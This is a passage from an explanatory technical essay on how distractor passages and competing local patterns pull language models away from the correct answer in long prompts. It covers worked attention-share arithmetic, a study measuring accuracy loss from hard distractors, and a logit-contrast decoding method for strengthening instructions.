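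*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests competition more directly. It keeps the total length fixed and surrounds the passage containing the answer with varying proportions of easy and hard distractors. The easy ones repeat a filler sentence about green grass, while the hard ones are closer to the question. If $A(p)$ is a model's accuracy when a proportion $p$ of the distractors is hard, the study's main measure is

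$$R = \frac{A(0) - A(0.1)}{A(0) - A(1)}$$

$R$ is the share of the total loss in accuracy that occurs by the time 10% of the distractors are hard. If accuracy fell steadily, $R$ would be 0.1. It was higher in most combinations of model, dataset and length, so a few hard distractors cause a disproportionate share of the loss.

This test keeps the answer passage the same and changes the text around it. The passage is highly distinctive in filler text about green grass, but not among passages on its own subject. Its loss of influence could therefore come from standing out less or from competing with more passages. These two causes are hard to separate, because any passage that resembles the answer both competes with it and makes it less distinctive.

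### One mechanism for both results

The formula for one token's share of a head's attention extends to a whole passage, and it shows why a good match can matter more than length. If the passage has $n_s$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens, and each of them has a lead of $m$ in attention score, the passage's share is

$$w = \frac{n_s e^{m}}{n_s e^{m} + n - n_s}$$

A passage of 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 gets 0.2% of the attention if $m$ is 0, 4% if $m$ is 3, and 45% if $m$ is 6. Doubling the passage's length has almost the same effect as raising $m$ by 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. Length therefore matters, as *Hidden in the Haystack* found, but a modest improvement in the match can make up for a large difference in length.

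The same arithmetic shows how a few rivals can do most of the damage. Treat each of 1,000 passages as a single item, and give the passage with the answer a score of 8, hard distractors a score of 7 and easy ones a score of 0:

| Hard distractors | Attention to the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| All 999 | 0.3% |

About 97% of the loss occurs by the time a tenth of the distractors are hard, even though each hard distractor matches the question slightly less well than the answer does. However, the scores are invented, and a head with only 2.6% of its attention on the answer might still pass on enough of the answer.

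A passage that resembles the question can therefore be an effective distractor and compete strongly with the passage that contains the answer. Lee and colleagues found that models gave distractor tokens a disproportionate share of attention, especially when the answer was wrong. That fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and the error might have caused the extra attention. Contextual entrainment could also contribute, although the related contexts that Niu and colleagues tested sometimes helped the model.

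A direct test would put the same short passage in a long text and change only the question, so that the passage contains the answer in one case and is irrelevant in the other. Researchers could then vary the passage's length, how many words it shares with the question and the number of similar passages, and replace common words with rarer synonyms. If the explanation is right, the features that make the passage easy to find when it is relevant should also make it harmful when it is not. If rarity itself matters, the synonyms should have an effect even when everything else stays the same.

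### Competing predictors, multiplied

Attention describes how a model gathers information, but the parts of a prompt can also disagree about what should come next. Suppose a prompt asks for the alphabet without the letter D, and the output so far is "A B C". The instruction calls for "E", while the sequence calls for "D". Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, describe the model's output as a product of two predictors, one that takes the whole context into account and one that follows only the local pattern:

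$$p_M(t) \propto p_C(t)^{\gamma}\, p_L(t)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $p_C$ is the prediction from the whole context, $p_L$ is the prediction from the local pattern, and $\gamma$ is the weight on $p_C$. This is a weighted average of their logits.

Suppose only "D" and "E" are possible and each predictor has a weight of one half. The first gives "E" a probability of 99%, and the second gives "D" a probability of 99.9%. Averaging the probabilities would leave "E" at about 50%. Multiplying them with these weights gives "E" only 24%, because the second predictor is more confident in log-odds (6.9 for "D" against 4.6 for "E"). A predictor that gave both letters equal probability would not push the result towards either, however much text it was based on.

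This account offers another way to reconcile the two kinds of test. A short segment can dominate if it makes one continuation almost certain, and a relevant passage can be outweighed if it supports its answer only weakly. The formula doesn't include the segment's length or rarity. The weight $\gamma$ could depend on them, but the account doesn't explain what determines $\gamma$.

It does suggest a remedy. If we run the model once with the full prompt and once without the instruction, the difference between the two sets of logits shows what the instruction contributed. Adding that difference again, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, strengthens the instruction:

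$$\ell_{\alpha} = \ell_M + \alpha\,(\ell_M - \ell_L)$$

where $\ell_M$ are the logits from the full prompt and $\ell_L$ those without the instruction. In the example, $\alpha = 1$ raises "E" from 24% to exactly the 99% that the first predictor gave it. With a real model, nobody knows the right value of $\alpha$, and too large a value also amplifies errors.

Douglas and colleagues tried this on 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, with four tasks in which a distracting pattern or instruction competes with the intended one. With $\alpha = 2$, the probability of a correct completion rose in 41 of the 44 model-task combinations. The average gain calculated from the individual results was about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 30. On the task of changing a familiar sequence, Llama-2-13B improved from 41.2% to 58.8%.

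The improvement shows that the instruction had an effect on the logits that was too weak to determine the output. It doesn't show that the model contains two separate predictors, since strengthening the instruction might help however the model works internally. The models are also old, and the method needs a prompt that divides cleanly into an instruction and the rest.

In the alphabet tasks, the dominant segment is a very common pattern. One prompt contained the letters P, Q, R and S, then a bracketed instruction to skip the second letter from there, and then T. An older OpenAI model still gave "U", the letter it should have skipped, a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.99 without the instruction. Removing the four letters before the instruction lowered the probability to 0.54. The instruction was more distinctive and probably more surprising than the letters, but a few familiar letters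 almost completely outweighed it.
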